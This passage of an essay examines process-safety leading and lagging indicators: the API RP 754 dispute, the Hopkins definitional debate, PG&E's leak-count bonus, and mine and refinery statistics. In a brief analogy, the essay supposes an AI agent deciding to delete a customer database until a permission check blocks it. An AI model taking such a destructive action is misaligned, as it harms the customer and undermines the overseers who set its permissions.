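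The two sides disagreed most about Tiers 3 and 4. Gomez complained that every site could define these indicators differently, so an A at one company might be a C minus at another. Keim said the variety was necessary because some plants do simple blending while others run violent reactions at extreme pressures, and the barriers differ. Keim's point is strong for indicators tied to particular equipment but weaker for something like the share of safety-critical inspections completed on time, which most companies already calculate. Don Holmstrom, who directed the CSB's western investigations office, added that regulators in other countries were already collecting leading indicators from some of the same companies.

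The parties also disagreed about who should write the rules. The Steelworkers had left the API committee in August 2009 because the company representatives, who each had a vote, kept outvoting the unions. Nibarger wanted a group that industry did not dominate, and a regulator to enforce its rules. Keim said the committee was broad and had included academics, government and labor. The CSB's board voted two to one to call API's response acceptable but unfinished.

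Nobody at the hearing claimed to know which indicators predict accidents. A board member asked for examples of leading indicators that had produced measurable improvements, but Gomez knew of no published study that rigorously showed one indicator to be better than another. Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, wanted indicators to help choose which refineries to inspect but said "we don't know what those indicators are yet". Gomez thought companies should fix problems without waiting for such studies, as when a gasket changes color because hydrogen fluoride is leaking through it.

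The union did win an early review. Chemical Processing (2017) reports that the committee reopened the standard in August 2013, after two full years of data, and the second edition followed in 2016. The 2021 edition kept the division between public and internal tiers, so Gomez's complaint about Tiers 3 and 4 still applied.

### Why a falling rate does not show that indicators work

Keim told the hearing that API expected to publish an industry-wide Tier 1 rate from the 2012 data, anonymous company results from the 2013 data and named companies' results from the 2014 data. Such figures can be used to check whether accidents become less common once companies start measuring. In the CCPS survey, two companies that had just introduced Tier 1 and Tier 2 indicators reported an immediate improvement.

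An immediate improvement is a little suspicious, because repairs and training take time. Companies may be more likely to introduce new safety measures after a bad year, and the year after a bad one is usually better whatever they do. At a company with only a few events a year, this effect alone could make the measures appear to work.

An industry-wide fall could not be luck in the same way, but it could come from changes in the definitions. At the time of the hearing, a fire counted as Tier 1 if it did $25,000 of damage. By the 2022 CCPS guide the threshold was $100,000, so a $60,000 fire had moved from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The 2021 editions also moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and removed spills of moderate acids and bases from both tiers. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amounts spilled. A fair comparison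 of 2012 with 2022 requires the original records, so that the old events can be reclassified under the new rules.

Even a real fall could have several causes. Nearly all US refiners adopted the standard within about two years, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar refineries without it. At the same time, they were responding to Texas City in other ways. From 2007 to 2011, OSHA ran a special inspection program that covered almost every refinery under its jurisdiction, except those in its voluntary safety program, and in 2009 it proposed $87 million in penalties against BP's Texas City refinery alone. Companies could have replaced old blowdown drums and moved trailers away from hazardous units without calculating an event rate.

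Publishing rates can also change what people report. A site near a threshold has some room for judgment in estimating how much leaked within an hour or what a fire cost, and it has more reason to choose the lower figure when the result will be public. Companies have less room for judgment in counting hours worked, but the hours can also change the rate, as the construction example shows.

A more convincing test would compare individual sites. If sites with worse Tier 3 and Tier 4 results in one year had more Tier 1 events in the next, after allowing for size and type of process, the indicators would have some predictive value. To show that using the indicators prevents accidents, researchers would also need to compare sites that adopted them at different times. Both tests require site-level data, which API leaves with the companies.

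## The argument over whether an indicator can lead

Before anyone can test whether leading indicators predict accidents, they have to decide which indicators are leading. The journal *Safety Science* devoted a special issue to this question in 2009, centered on *Thinking about process safety indicators*. In that paper, Hopkins examined two influential documents, the Baker Panel's report on BP and HSE's guide, and found that neither used the terms "leading" and "lagging" consistently.

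### How the Baker Panel and HSE used the words

Hopkins found the Baker Panel working with several ideas of what makes an indicator lagging:

1. It measures harm, such as injuries and property damage. But the panel's examples included alarm failures and losses of containment, which often harm nobody.
2. It measures failure of any kind. But people don't normally call it a lagging indicator when operators exceed a safe limit or ignore a procedure, and those are failures too.
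3. It comes after the fact, too late to show how well a company manages safety now. But the panel thought BP's most important new indicator should be a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries.
4. It comes from keeping track of unwanted events, while leading indicators come from planned inspections and tests. The panel's example of a leading indicator was the share of equipment overdue for inspection. A plant can fall behind on inspections while all its equipment works, or keep up with them and find that much of it is broken.

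The panel also criticized BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks the problem was instead that BP's injury rate measured personal safety rather than process safety. A leading indicator of falls and cuts would have misled BP just as badly.

HSE defines "leading" and "lagging" separately for each barrier, which is tidier, but Hopkins found that its guide uses three different rules for telling them apart. The table applies these rules to alarms.

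| What the indicator counts | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's rule that inputs lead and outcomes lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Under the formal definition, the same broken alarm counts toward a leading indicator if a technician finds it before the tank overfills, and toward a lagging indicator if the tank overfills first.

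### What Hopkins would measure

Hopkins sees little point in settling the definitions. The companies he had studied used whatever information they had about the state of their barriers, including late repairs, failed tests, bypassed safety devices and leaks, without classifying it. He would prioritize failures in use, because each one brings the plant closer to an accident. If those are too rare to calculate a rate, he would have companies count failures found in tests, or check whether they are running the tests at all.

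*Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, Hopkins's working paper for the CSB's Macondo inquiry, drops both terms and applies this reasoning to blowouts. The Gulf of Mexico had 39 blowouts from 1992 to 2006, too few for a useful annual rate. Hopkins therefore suggests counting kicks, which are unwanted flows of oil, gas or water into a well and the immediate precursors of blowouts. He would also measure how long crews take to notice them. On the night of the Macondo blowout, the drillers took about 40 minutes to notice the kick, and about a month earlier another kick on the same rig had gone unnoticed for 33 minutes.

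Response time is an attractive indicator because instruments already record the data and crews can improve it. But two slow responses on a rig that later blew out are weak evidence that slow responses predict blowouts, without response times from rigs that did not blow out. A lower kick count also may not mean a lower risk of blowouts. A blowout starts with a kick, so a company with no kicks would have no blowouts, but it could halve its kicks by preventing the easy ones and leave the dangerous ones as common as before.

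### The replies in *Safety Science*

Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, reviews more than 20 contributions to the dispute. Several of the people who replied to Hopkins wanted to keep the distinction, but for different reasons:

- Andrew Hale tied it to the accident sequence. An indicator leads if it comes before the harm, or at least before the loss of control that leads to the harm. The same measurement could lead in one context and lag in another.
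- Kathryn Mearns tied it to use. Leading indicators give people information that helps them respond to changing circumstances and avoid bad outcomes. She also raised the question of how leading indicators relate to lagging ones.
- Urban Kjellén tied it to the organization. Leading indicators track changes in how a company works that could raise or lower its risk.
- Johnny Dyreborg and Patrick Hudson also kept the distinction, though Dyreborg thought an indicator's label could depend on its use. Hudson doubted that small events lead to large ones in any simple proportion.

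Gerard Zwetsloot cared more about whether an indicator helps a company learn than about how to classify it. John Wreathall and David Woods also thought other questions were more important. Wreathall's reply, "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!", traced the terms to economics.

According to Mazri, Hopkins (2009) sorted the competing views into two groups in *Reply to comments*. One group defines leading and lagging relative to a particular barrier, as HSE does. The other uses one fixed dividing line, usually the loss of containment, with leading indicators before it and lagging ones after. Hopkins found that the first group gave the same indicator different labels in different circumstances, and that the second group disagreed about where the line was.

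Mearns raised the most useful question, which is whether anyone can see lagging indicators improve after a manager spends money on a leading indicator and acts on it. The other replies mostly propose definitions, which can be more or less convenient but can't be wrong the way a prediction can.

### Is a near miss a leading indicator?

Many safety managers call near misses leading indicators because they think of them as precursors to major accidents. Travers (2016), in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!*, disagrees. Ian Travers helped write HSE's guide, and his argument starts from what each barrier is for:

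1. Every barrier has an intended outcome. For level control, the liquid stays within its normal range during filling.
2. If the liquid goes above that range, level control has failed, even if the liquid never reaches the first alarm.
3. A near miss of this kind is therefore the bad outcome of a failed barrier, and indicators of bad outcomes are lagging.

Travers wants to rename near misses "adverse system outcomes" because he thinks people dismiss a near miss as unimportant or lucky. His second step, a rule for what counts as a failure, is the most useful part of his argument. In 15 of the 19 Texas City startups before the disaster, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. Under his rule, each of these was a failure of level control, whether or not it was also a near miss.

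The "never" is too strong, because a near miss can lag one event and lead another. It comes after the failure of one barrier and may come before an explosion. *The Role of Leading and Lagging Indicators in OSH Performance Management* (2020) quotes the safety writer Fred Manuele on the odd result that near misses are lagging indicators while an analysis of their trend can be a leading one. Manuele suggested that at some point the distinction becomes "gibberish".

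Travers himself says the information matters much more than the label. He complains that companies chase leading indicators and end up with obscure ones. The most common measure of competence he has seen is the number of people who attended a particular training course. He would rather have someone watch workers do a critical task and question them about its hazards, though he admits people are more likely to follow the procedure while being watched.

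The type of near miss matters too. *Indicator blues*, from the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, warns against using minor near misses to express the risk of a major accident. A dropped wrench and an overfilled tank could go into the same near-miss database, but Travers would treat only the overfilled tank as a sign of failing process safety.

### Mazri's case against the classification

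Mazri thinks the disagreement comes from a badly built classification. In a good one, the members of each class resemble each other, the classes differ clearly, and together they cover everything. The division into leading and lagging indicators fails because it sorts them by time alone, and people measure that time from different points.

In economics, a leading indicator anticipates a turning point, such as when growth becomes decline, and economists largely agree on what a turning point is. In safety, the turning point could be a leak, the weakening of a barrier or a change in the organization. People choose among these based on how they think accidents happen. Mazri would instead classify each indicator by its measurement and formula, the theory of safety behind it, and how people use it.

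This is a good argument against treating "leading" as a fixed property of an indicator, but a weaker one against using the word at all. An indicator can lead one event and lag another, so "leading" is still useful once somebody names the event. Mazri accepts that decision-makers are right to want early warning. The three-part scheme is more informative, but it doesn't identify which indicators give that warning either.

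Mazri suggests connecting leading indicators to more immediate results. If a company trains its workers to recognize process safety incidents, it could check whether they report more of them, without waiting for the number of accidents to fall. This would show whether the training changed reporting, but not whether better reporting prevents explosions.

### One relief valve under each scheme

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises above its normal range and a relief valve opens. The gas burns off at a flare, the valve closes, and nobody is hurt. The labels below follow from each definition, though most of the authors did not discuss this case.

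| Scheme | What decides the label | Label for the valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| Baker Panel, by harm | Whether anyone or anything suffered harm | Not lagging |
| Baker Panel, by monitoring | Whether it was an unwanted event or a planned check | Lagging |
| HSE, with pressure control as the barrier | Whether the barrier failed in use | Lagging |
| HSE, with the relief valve as the barrier | Whether the barrier failed in use | Neither, because the valve worked |
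| Fixed line at loss of containment | Whether the gas escaped containment | Disputed |
| Hale | Whether it came before harm or loss of control | Leading for an explosion, lagging for the loss of pressure control |
| Mearns | Whether it helps someone respond | Leading if someone can act on it |
| Kjellén | Whether it reveals a change in the organization | Leading if a series of openings reveals one |
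| Travers | Whether pressure stayed within its normal range | Lagging |
| Mazri | Who uses the figure, and for what | Lagging for the engineer who controls pressure, leading for a manager worried about explosions |
| Hopkins | Whether such events are frequent enough to count | No label needed |

Even a fixed line at loss of containment leaves some cases in dispute. Hopkins points out that gas caught and burned by a second system has logically already left its primary container, but some commentators deny that this counts as a loss of containment. API avoids the question by putting the event in Tier 3, as a demand on a safety system.

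An AI agent's blocked command raises the same problem. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a customer database, the check worked but the agent's judgment failed. The blocked command comes after the agent's bad decision and may come before a successful deletion on another system without such a check. We would need data to know whether it makes that deletion more likely.

### When the count becomes a target

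Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Hopkins's warning about shorter training courses is an example.

A bonus doesn't have to be large to have this effect. Safety counted for little in the bonuses at Texas City, but the reported injury rate fell so far in 2004 that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. Hopkins thinks a bonus also works as praise. In *Do incentives work?*, Maslen and Hopkins studied 11 companies in hazardous industries and concluded that incentives affect managers partly because managers need approval and recognition.

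Van Derbeken reported in the San Francisco Chronicle article *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* that until 2007 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, paid bonuses to managers whose crews reported fewer leaks in the small pipes that carry gas to homes. After the bonuses ended, the company had to reinspect the whole system, and the average number of high-priority leaks that crews reported each year rose almost tenfold.

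Other evidence supports the basic story. According to CBS News' *PG&E Memo Says Downgrading Leaks Could Cut Costs* (2012), PG&E ended the bonus after whistleblowers complained and its board found that supervisors had been encouraged to ignore possible safety threats. News & Review's *Leaky safety system* reports that an internal audit in April 2008 found the policy was producing inaccurate surveys. The state regulator's letter to the company, CPUC's *Issues from PG&E-- USRB Meeting of October 30, 2008* (2009), says a consultant sampled five of PG&E's divisions and found that leak surveys going back to 2004 "were not effective".

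The bonus probably does not explain the whole tenfold increase. *SfChron Article* (Prosper and Ramaiya, 2011), an email exchange, includes PG&E's account to the regulator. In that account, which does not mention the bonus, the company says it found inconsistent methods of surveying and grading leaks. It introduced new grading criteria, retrained all its surveyors and resurveyed almost five million gas connections by 2010. Better-trained crews who search more thoroughly will find more leaks, and new criteria can move a leak into the high-priority group. The company also found that employees in Sonoma County had logged surveys that never took place.

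The case is also separate from the 2010 San Bruno explosion, which killed eight people. The explosion involved a large transmission pipe, while the bonus concerned the small distribution pipes.

PG&E's experience challenges Hopkins's view that counts of failures resist manipulation better than counts of activity. A leak is a failure, but it is counted only if someone looks for it properly, so a crew could lower the count by hurrying, without recording anything false.

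### Remedies for a corrupted count

One remedy is to choose events that are hard to hide. Hopkins prefers counting kicks to measuring gas releases by weight, because a company has to estimate that weight from the pressure, the duration and the size of the hole. Precise definitions also help, though they can be strange. The Baker Panel's definition of a fire, for example, included a short circuit in a 120-volt switch.

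Hopkins also proposes matching the goals to each manager's job. A personnel manager has little control over gas leaks but can make sure that qualified people fill the safety-critical jobs. In one company he studied, the chief executive wrote individual objectives for senior managers and rated them on a four-step scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all". This makes it harder for managers to focus on improving a single number, but the ratings depend on the chief executive's judgment. When an activity measure looks bad, Hopkins advises finding out why before punishing anyone, since the staff may lack the time or money to do the work.

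Maslen and Hopkins argue that if companies keep using incentives for financial results, they must also include incentives for preventing major accidents. Removing safety from bonuses altogether would leave managers with a personal reason to cut costs and no matching reason to prevent an explosion.

*Safety Performance Indicators*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns against treating indicators as an end in themselves. It recommends that the plant's operator define them, and generally not a government agency, though the two may agree on a set to share with inspectors. Leaving the definition to operators could reduce the pressure to produce a good number for outsiders. It also makes plants harder to compare, which was Gomez's complaint about API's lower tiers, and it would not have addressed PG&E's bonus, which came from inside the company.

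Sampling is the remedy with the best evidence in the PG&E case, because people discovered that the surveys were unreliable by rechecking a sample of the work. A company could do this routinely, with inspectors whose pay doesn't depend on the result.

### Testing the link to harm

The Dutch public health institute RIVM offers requirements that apply whether or not an indicator is called leading. The indicator should have a causal connection to something that can create a real risk, people should be able to attach a concrete action to it, and they should measure it often enough to see a trend.

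The causal connection is the hardest to establish. Mazri notes that nobody has proved a simple statistical relationship between small process safety events and major accidents. HSE's approach makes the problem easier by relating an indicator to the failure of one barrier instead of to a major accident. A company can check whether alarms that often fail tests also fail often in use, and it may have enough failures to get an answer. But this tests one barrier at a time, and the Texas City explosion required several to fail together.

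A company that compared relief valve openings with later losses of containment across its plants would also have to record how each plant responded to the openings. If managers treat every opening as a warning and fix the cause, the plants with the most openings may have no more leaks than the others, and a good indicator would look useless. Whether the company called the openings leading or lagging would not change the result.

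## Statistical tests of whether indicators predicted incidents

A few research groups have compared injury rates, worker surveys, counts of small incidents and activations of safety equipment with accident records across many sites. Some of these indicators predicted later incidents, mostly weakly, but nobody has shown that any of them predicts rare disasters.

### Injury rates and chemical accidents

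In April 2010 the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, was due to receive an industry safety award based on its injury rate. Then a heat exchanger failed, killing seven workers. CSB staff listed several plants like this at the 2012 hearing, but a fair test also has to include plants that had no accident.

In _Linking OII and RMP*Info Data_, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) ran such a test on the US chemical industry. They matched 1,086 of the 15,219 facilities that had filed accident histories with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to their injury and illness records at OSHA. Both sets of records covered 1996 to 2000. Of the matched facilities, 53 had a serious accident, meaning one that caused a death, an evacuation, sheltering indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

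The 53 facilities with serious accidents reported fewer injuries and illnesses than the others, at 2.6 a year per 100 workers compared with 3.5.

This is probably because they do different work. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and more dangerous chemicals. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score. For each chemical, they divided the largest quantity on site by EPA's reporting threshold and took the base-2 logarithm, then added up the results. A plant with one chemical at four times the threshold and another at twice the threshold would score 2 + 1 = 3.

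Comparing facilities with similar scores removed the odd negative link, but no clear positive link replaced it. The p-values were 0.14 for accidents with injuries and 0.091 for the other serious accidents, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong by chance if there is no real link.) There was a hint that facilities with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers also had more accidents with injuries. A very high injury rate may therefore be a warning, but a low rate is not good evidence that a facility is safe from serious accidents.

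The study has no time lag, so even a strong link would not have shown that injuries come first. An accident that hurts workers also adds to the facility's injury rate, which should have made a link easier to find. But 53 facilities are too few to rule out a moderate link.

### Surveys of workers

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) tested whether employees' views of safety at their site predicted incidents there. In 2007 a large international manufacturer asked about 16,000 employees how much they agreed with 12 statements about safety at their site, and about half replied. The study averaged the answers of 7,728 employees at 62 sites and compared these averages with each site's spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey.

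The best predictor was agreement with the statement "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site". Its correlation with the next year's small fires (those that did less than $10,000 of damage) was −0.44, meaning that sites where more workers agreed tended to have fewer fires. It accounted for about 19% of the variation in small fires between sites. Its correlation with the more serious class of spills was −0.42. Agreement that health and safety problems are promptly corrected had somewhat weaker correlations, −0.34 with small fires and −0.29 with those spills.

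Housekeeping is a plausible indicator because leaks are easier to notice in a tidy plant, and a site that neglects cleaning may also neglect its valves. But several statements that sound more relevant did not predict incidents, including one about operators' power to shut down equipment and one that the site adequately monitors its leading indicators of process safety. The latter's correlations with the various kinds of incident were between −0.05 and 0.16, so sites where more workers agreed with it did not have fewer incidents.

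There are several reasons for caution:

- **Many tests.** The survey produced 144 correlations with the following year's incidents. Five were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. All five were in the expected direction and came from the same two statements, which is more encouraging. But sites with many fires probably have many spills too, so one lucky statement could succeed several times.
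- **Persistent differences between sites.** The correlations with the previous year's incidents were about as strong. Payne and colleagues conclude that workers' perceptions both lead and lag. It could also be that some sites are messy and have fires every year. To show that the survey adds something, the researchers would have to check whether it improves on a forecast based on last year's fires.
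- **Site size.** The analysis uses the number of incidents at each site, apparently without adjusting for how big the site is.
- **Severity.** Incidents in the top class, such as those with more than $150,000 of property damage, were too rare to analyze.

A smaller study supports the general result. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey by Kongsvik and colleagues of 2,188 workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations. Workers' views of safety predicted incidents over the next 12 months, and incidents over the previous 12 months predicted workers' views. This study has the same problem with persistent differences, but it covered a different industry and used a different survey, so the link is probably not a fluke of one company.

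### The accident triangle

In 1931 the safety writer Herbert Heinrich claimed that for each major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. This ratio is now called the accident triangle or safety triangle. His original data are not available, so nobody can check it. People have since used the triangle to argue that a site with many small incidents is heading for a fatal one, and that preventing the small incidents will prevent the deaths.

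The best tests come from American mines, which must report injuries and certain near misses to a federal agency. Two published analyses use overlapping data, and several of the researchers behind them work at NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research.

From 2006 to 2017, the mines reported 469 deaths, 1,010 permanently disabling injuries, 60,735 injuries with lost or restricted days, 29,534 other reportable injuries and 13,754 near misses. That is about 29 near misses and 190 lesser injuries for each death, which does not match Heinrich's ratio. Any such ratio depends heavily on the reporting rules. Here there are fewer near misses than injuries because mines only have to report serious near misses, such as roof falls and hoist failures.

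To test whether small incidents predict deaths, Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used each mine's incidents in one year to predict whether it would have a fatal event in the next. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presents the results for 27,466 mines and 668 fatal events from 2000 to 2012. Yorio and colleagues then ran a similar test on 24,910 mines and 413 fatal events from 2006 to 2017. The table gives the factor by which one additional incident multiplies the odds of a fatal event the following year. "Not significant" means that chance could easily explain the result.

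| One additional incident | 2000–2012, ignoring hours worked | 2000–2012, adjusting for hours worked | 2006–2017, adjusting for hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 1.13 (not significant) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

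Most of the effect in the first column comes from mine size. Mines with more workers have more injuries and more deaths, so a mine with a disabling injury is probably large. Moore and colleagues think adjusting for size may also remove some of the real effect, so they treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as lower and upper bounds. I would rely on the adjusted figures, because anyone deciding which mines to inspect already knows how big they are.

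The adjusted results for injuries are inconsistent, even though the earlier and later datasets share seven years. Disabling injuries predicted deaths only in the earlier data, while the other two kinds of injury predicted deaths only in the later data. Near misses were the only indicator that predicted deaths in both datasets.

Even that effect is small. The averages that Yorio and colleagues report imply about 180,000 mine-years, so a mine had roughly a 0.23% chance of a fatal event in a given year. Each additional near miss multiplies the odds by 1.03, so ten would multiply them by about 1.34 and raise that chance to 0.31%. Closing such mines for a year would prevent a fatal event about once in 320 closures. The result is better suited to deciding which mines to inspect first than which to close.

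Moore and colleagues got stronger results by counting lost and restricted days instead of injuries. After they adjusted for hours, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal event the next year as mines that lost none, and mines that lost 17 to 100 days were 1.79 times as likely. This looks more like a triangle, with more severe injuries being a stronger warning sign. But they chose the cut-offs "through an iterative approach", which probably makes the link look stronger than it is. To check it, they would need to test the same cut-offs on new data.

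The lead time is also vague. When Yorio and Moore tried monthly counts instead of yearly ones, the effects disappeared because almost every month had no incidents. A high count is therefore a reason to worry about next year, but it isn't enough reason for a manager to stop work this week.

### Near misses and relief valves at Celanese

Findings from mines may not apply to refineries, and injuries are not among the indicators in API's lower tiers. The chemical company Celanese came closer to testing those indicators. In *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance*, Kessler and Forest (2012) examined whether near misses, activations of automatic safety shutdowns and openings of pressure relief devices predicted incidents as API defines them. They counted a shutdown activation only if it had a genuine cause.

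Their main statistical tool was the chi-square test, which compares the counts in a table with the counts expected if two things were unrelated. Suppose a plant has records for 60 months, and a relief valve opened in 20 of them and an incident occurred in 12. If the two are unrelated, about 4 of the 12 months with an incident should also be months when the valve opened.

| | Incident | No incident |
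|---|---|---|
| Relief valve opened | 8 (expected 4) | 12 (expected 16) |
| No opening | 4 (expected 8) | 36 (expected 32) |

For each cell, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results here add up to 4 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 7.5. A sum above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so openings and incidents at this plant appear to be linked.

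A strong correlation between relief valve openings and leaks would not by itself give a plant a leading indicator, because a single surge in pressure can cause both within the same minute, leaving no time for a warning. The plant would have to compare openings in one month with incidents in the next.

Kessler and Forest offer their approach as a way for a site to check whether it is tracking the right things. This is sensible because barriers differ so much between plants. A journal version, Forest and Kessler (2013), adds control charts, which help separate normal variation from a real shift. But the work did not settle which indicators to use, and in *Know Your Limits*, Forest (2018) was still writing about "the elusive search for effective leading indicators". He thought that operation outside safe limits could be a good indicator if companies chose the limits well, because operators can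 respond before anything leaks.

The next step would be to pool data from many companies and test whether Tier 3 and 4 indicators predict Tier 1 events. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, asked for the revised standard to use data this way. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* also says the standard "entirely fails to address" the statistical validity and power of its indicators. The agency closed its recommendation in October 2022, after the third edition. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) praises the new severity scores and other improvements but does not mention statistical power or any test of prediction.

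### How many site-years a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Low power is the main obstacle to studying rare accidents. Suppose a site has a major event once every ten years on average, and a safety measure would halve that rate. We follow *n* site-years with the measure and *n* without it.

1. Without the measure we expect 0.1*n* events, and with it 0.05*n*. The expected difference is 0.05*n*.
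2. If events are independent, the variance of each count equals its expected value. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.1*n* + 0.05*n* = 0.15*n*, and its standard deviation is √(0.15*n*).
3. For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of getting there, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 2.8 in total.
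4. Setting 0.05*n* = 2.8 × √(0.15*n*) gives *n* = 2.8² × 0.15 ÷ 0.05², which is about 470.

So the study needs about 470 site-years in each group. The expected number of events is then 47 without the measure and about 24 with it. The same arithmetic applies to a warning sign that divides sites into two equal groups, one with twice the event rate of the other.

The general formula, for event rates *a* and *b*, is *n* = 7.84 × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)². It gives these approximate requirements:

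| Average time between events at a site | Site-years per group to detect a halving | Site-years per group to detect a cut of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47 | 220 |
| 10 years | 470 | 2,200 |
| 100 years | 4,700 | 22,000 |

AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, received data from 95 refineries for 2022. If half of them adopted a measure, it would take ten years to detect a halving of events that happen once a decade per refinery. For events that happen once a century, it would take a hundred years, and every refinery would have changed by then. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that all sites start with the same risk and that companies adopt the measure at random. The mine studies could detect much smaller effects because they covered so many mines.

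Researchers can make the problem easier by predicting something more common. The 95 refineries had 92 Tier 1 events in 2022, or about one each, so a single year of data from all of them would be enough to detect a doubling between two equal groups. The chemical company BASF also counts smaller incidents and analyzes their causes, according to Schwarz (2016), in *What Drives Process Safety Performance?*. The drawback is that an indicator which predicts moderate leaks may not predict explosions. (AI agents raise the same problem with their rarest failures, though they run far more sessions than there are refineries.)

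### Reporting bias

Most of these studies count reported incidents, so a site's count can be higher because it has more incidents or because its workers report a larger share of them. Suppose one plant has 100 near misses a year and its workers report 60% of them, while another has 200 and its workers report 20%. The records contain 60 near misses at the first plant and 40 at the second, so the second looks safer although it had twice as many. If the better reporting comes from a better safety culture, sites with more reported near misses can have fewer accidents.

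The mine data contain a likely example. In the year after a fatal event, a mine's reported near misses were 67% higher than otherwise expected, while its injuries did not rise significantly. Yorio and colleagues think workers become more likely to report near misses after a death. That seems right to me, although the mine may also have become more dangerous. The increase occurred even though reporting was mandatory.

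In Payne and colleagues' study, none of the 12 survey statements significantly predicted the next year's near misses, although two predicted small fires. If workers at well-run sites have fewer near misses but report more of those they have, the two effects could cancel out.

Yorio and colleagues cite research in commercial aviation in which more reported incidents were associated with fewer deaths. They also cite construction studies in which efforts to push low injury numbers close to zero made deaths more likely. One explanation is that people under pressure to keep numbers low learn to keep quiet about risks. In a comparison of US states that they cite, most states had high death rates and low injury rates, or the reverse. Deaths are hard to hide, so underreporting of injuries probably explains part of this pattern.

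National trends have similar problems. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* notes that the US rate of recordable injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while the 5,190 deaths in 2016 were the most in eight years. These figures are weak evidence against the idea that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths, because they compare an injury rate with a number of deaths, and a larger workforce will have more deaths at the same level of risk.

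Definitions can have as large an effect as reporting habits. AFPM's figures for refineries look like a great success at first, with Tier 1 events falling from 225 in 2011 to 92 in 2022. But nearly all of the fall happened in two steps:

| Years | Tier 1 events a year at US refineries |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 225 |
| 2012–2015 | 147 to 164 |
| 2016–2022 | 85 to 116 |

Gradual improvements in maintenance and training would not usually produce this pattern. The first drop came after the first year in the series, when companies were still getting used to the definitions. The second came in 2016, the year API published its second edition. The rate at petrochemical plants also fell by a third that year. If the higher damage threshold for fires dates from that edition, many events may simply have moved to Tier 2. AFPM warns against treating year-to-year changes as real changes in safety.

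### Common causes

An indicator can also correlate with accidents because a third factor affects both. In the chemical industry study that factor was the type of plant, and in the mine studies it was partly the size of the mine.

The type of mine may be another common cause. The mine studies adjusted for hours worked but not for mine type. In the 2000–2012 data, roof falls made up 73% of reported near misses. Almost half of the mines in the later study were sand and gravel operations, which generally work in the open and so have no roof falls. Near misses may therefore predict deaths partly because they show which mines are underground, something inspectors already know. A comparison of only underground coal mines would be more convincing.

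Small and fatal incidents also have different causes. Handling materials caused about a third of the injuries with lost or restricted workdays and almost half of the permanent disabilities, but it was not among the ten leading causes of death. Vehicles and other powered haulage caused the most deaths, at 29%, but only 10% of the injuries with lost workdays. Roof falls caused 9% of deaths, despite their share of near misses.

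A mine could therefore prevent a large share of its injuries by teaching people to lift properly, without reducing anyone's risk of being killed by a truck. Its injury count would fall and become a worse predictor of deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite Linda Bellamy, who studied 23,000 serious incidents and concluded that frequent minor incidents are informative about severe ones only when both involve the same type of hazard. This is the most useful version of the triangle. A company worried about vehicle deaths, for example, should count minor vehicle collisions.

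A common cause behind an indicator and an incident matters less if the indicator is used only for prediction. A regulator can use poor housekeeping to choose which sites to visit as long as untidy sites have more fires, even if tidying up wouldn't prevent any. But a manager who wants fewer fires needs to know whether tidying up would help. If a shortage of maintenance staff causes both the mess and the fires, ordering the remaining staff to sweep more could lead to more fires by leaving them less time for maintenance.

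### Which links have support

| Proposed link | Support |
|---|---|
| Poor housekeeping and slow correction of problems, as workers see them, predict small fires and spills | Some, from one company, with a broadly similar result offshore |
| Serious near misses predict deaths at the same mine | A small effect in two overlapping datasets, which may partly reflect the type of mine |
| Injuries predict deaths at the same mine | Mixed, depending on the years and the kind of injury |
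| Low injury rates mean fewer serious chemical accidents | None in the one large comparison |
| Relief valve openings and automatic shutdowns predict leaks | A clear mechanism, but little public data |
| Overdue inspections and action items predict leaks | Mostly plausibility |
| Any of these predicts an explosion with many deaths | Plausibility and accident investigations |

The weak evidence in the row on overdue work is a concern because overdue action items were the most popular indicators in the CCPS survey. The closest statistical evidence comes from a statement in Payne and colleagues' survey that the site has systems to prevent large backlogs. Agreement with the statement had a correlation of −0.25 with the next year's more serious spills, which is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Inspections are still worth doing, because a corroded pipe will eventually leak.

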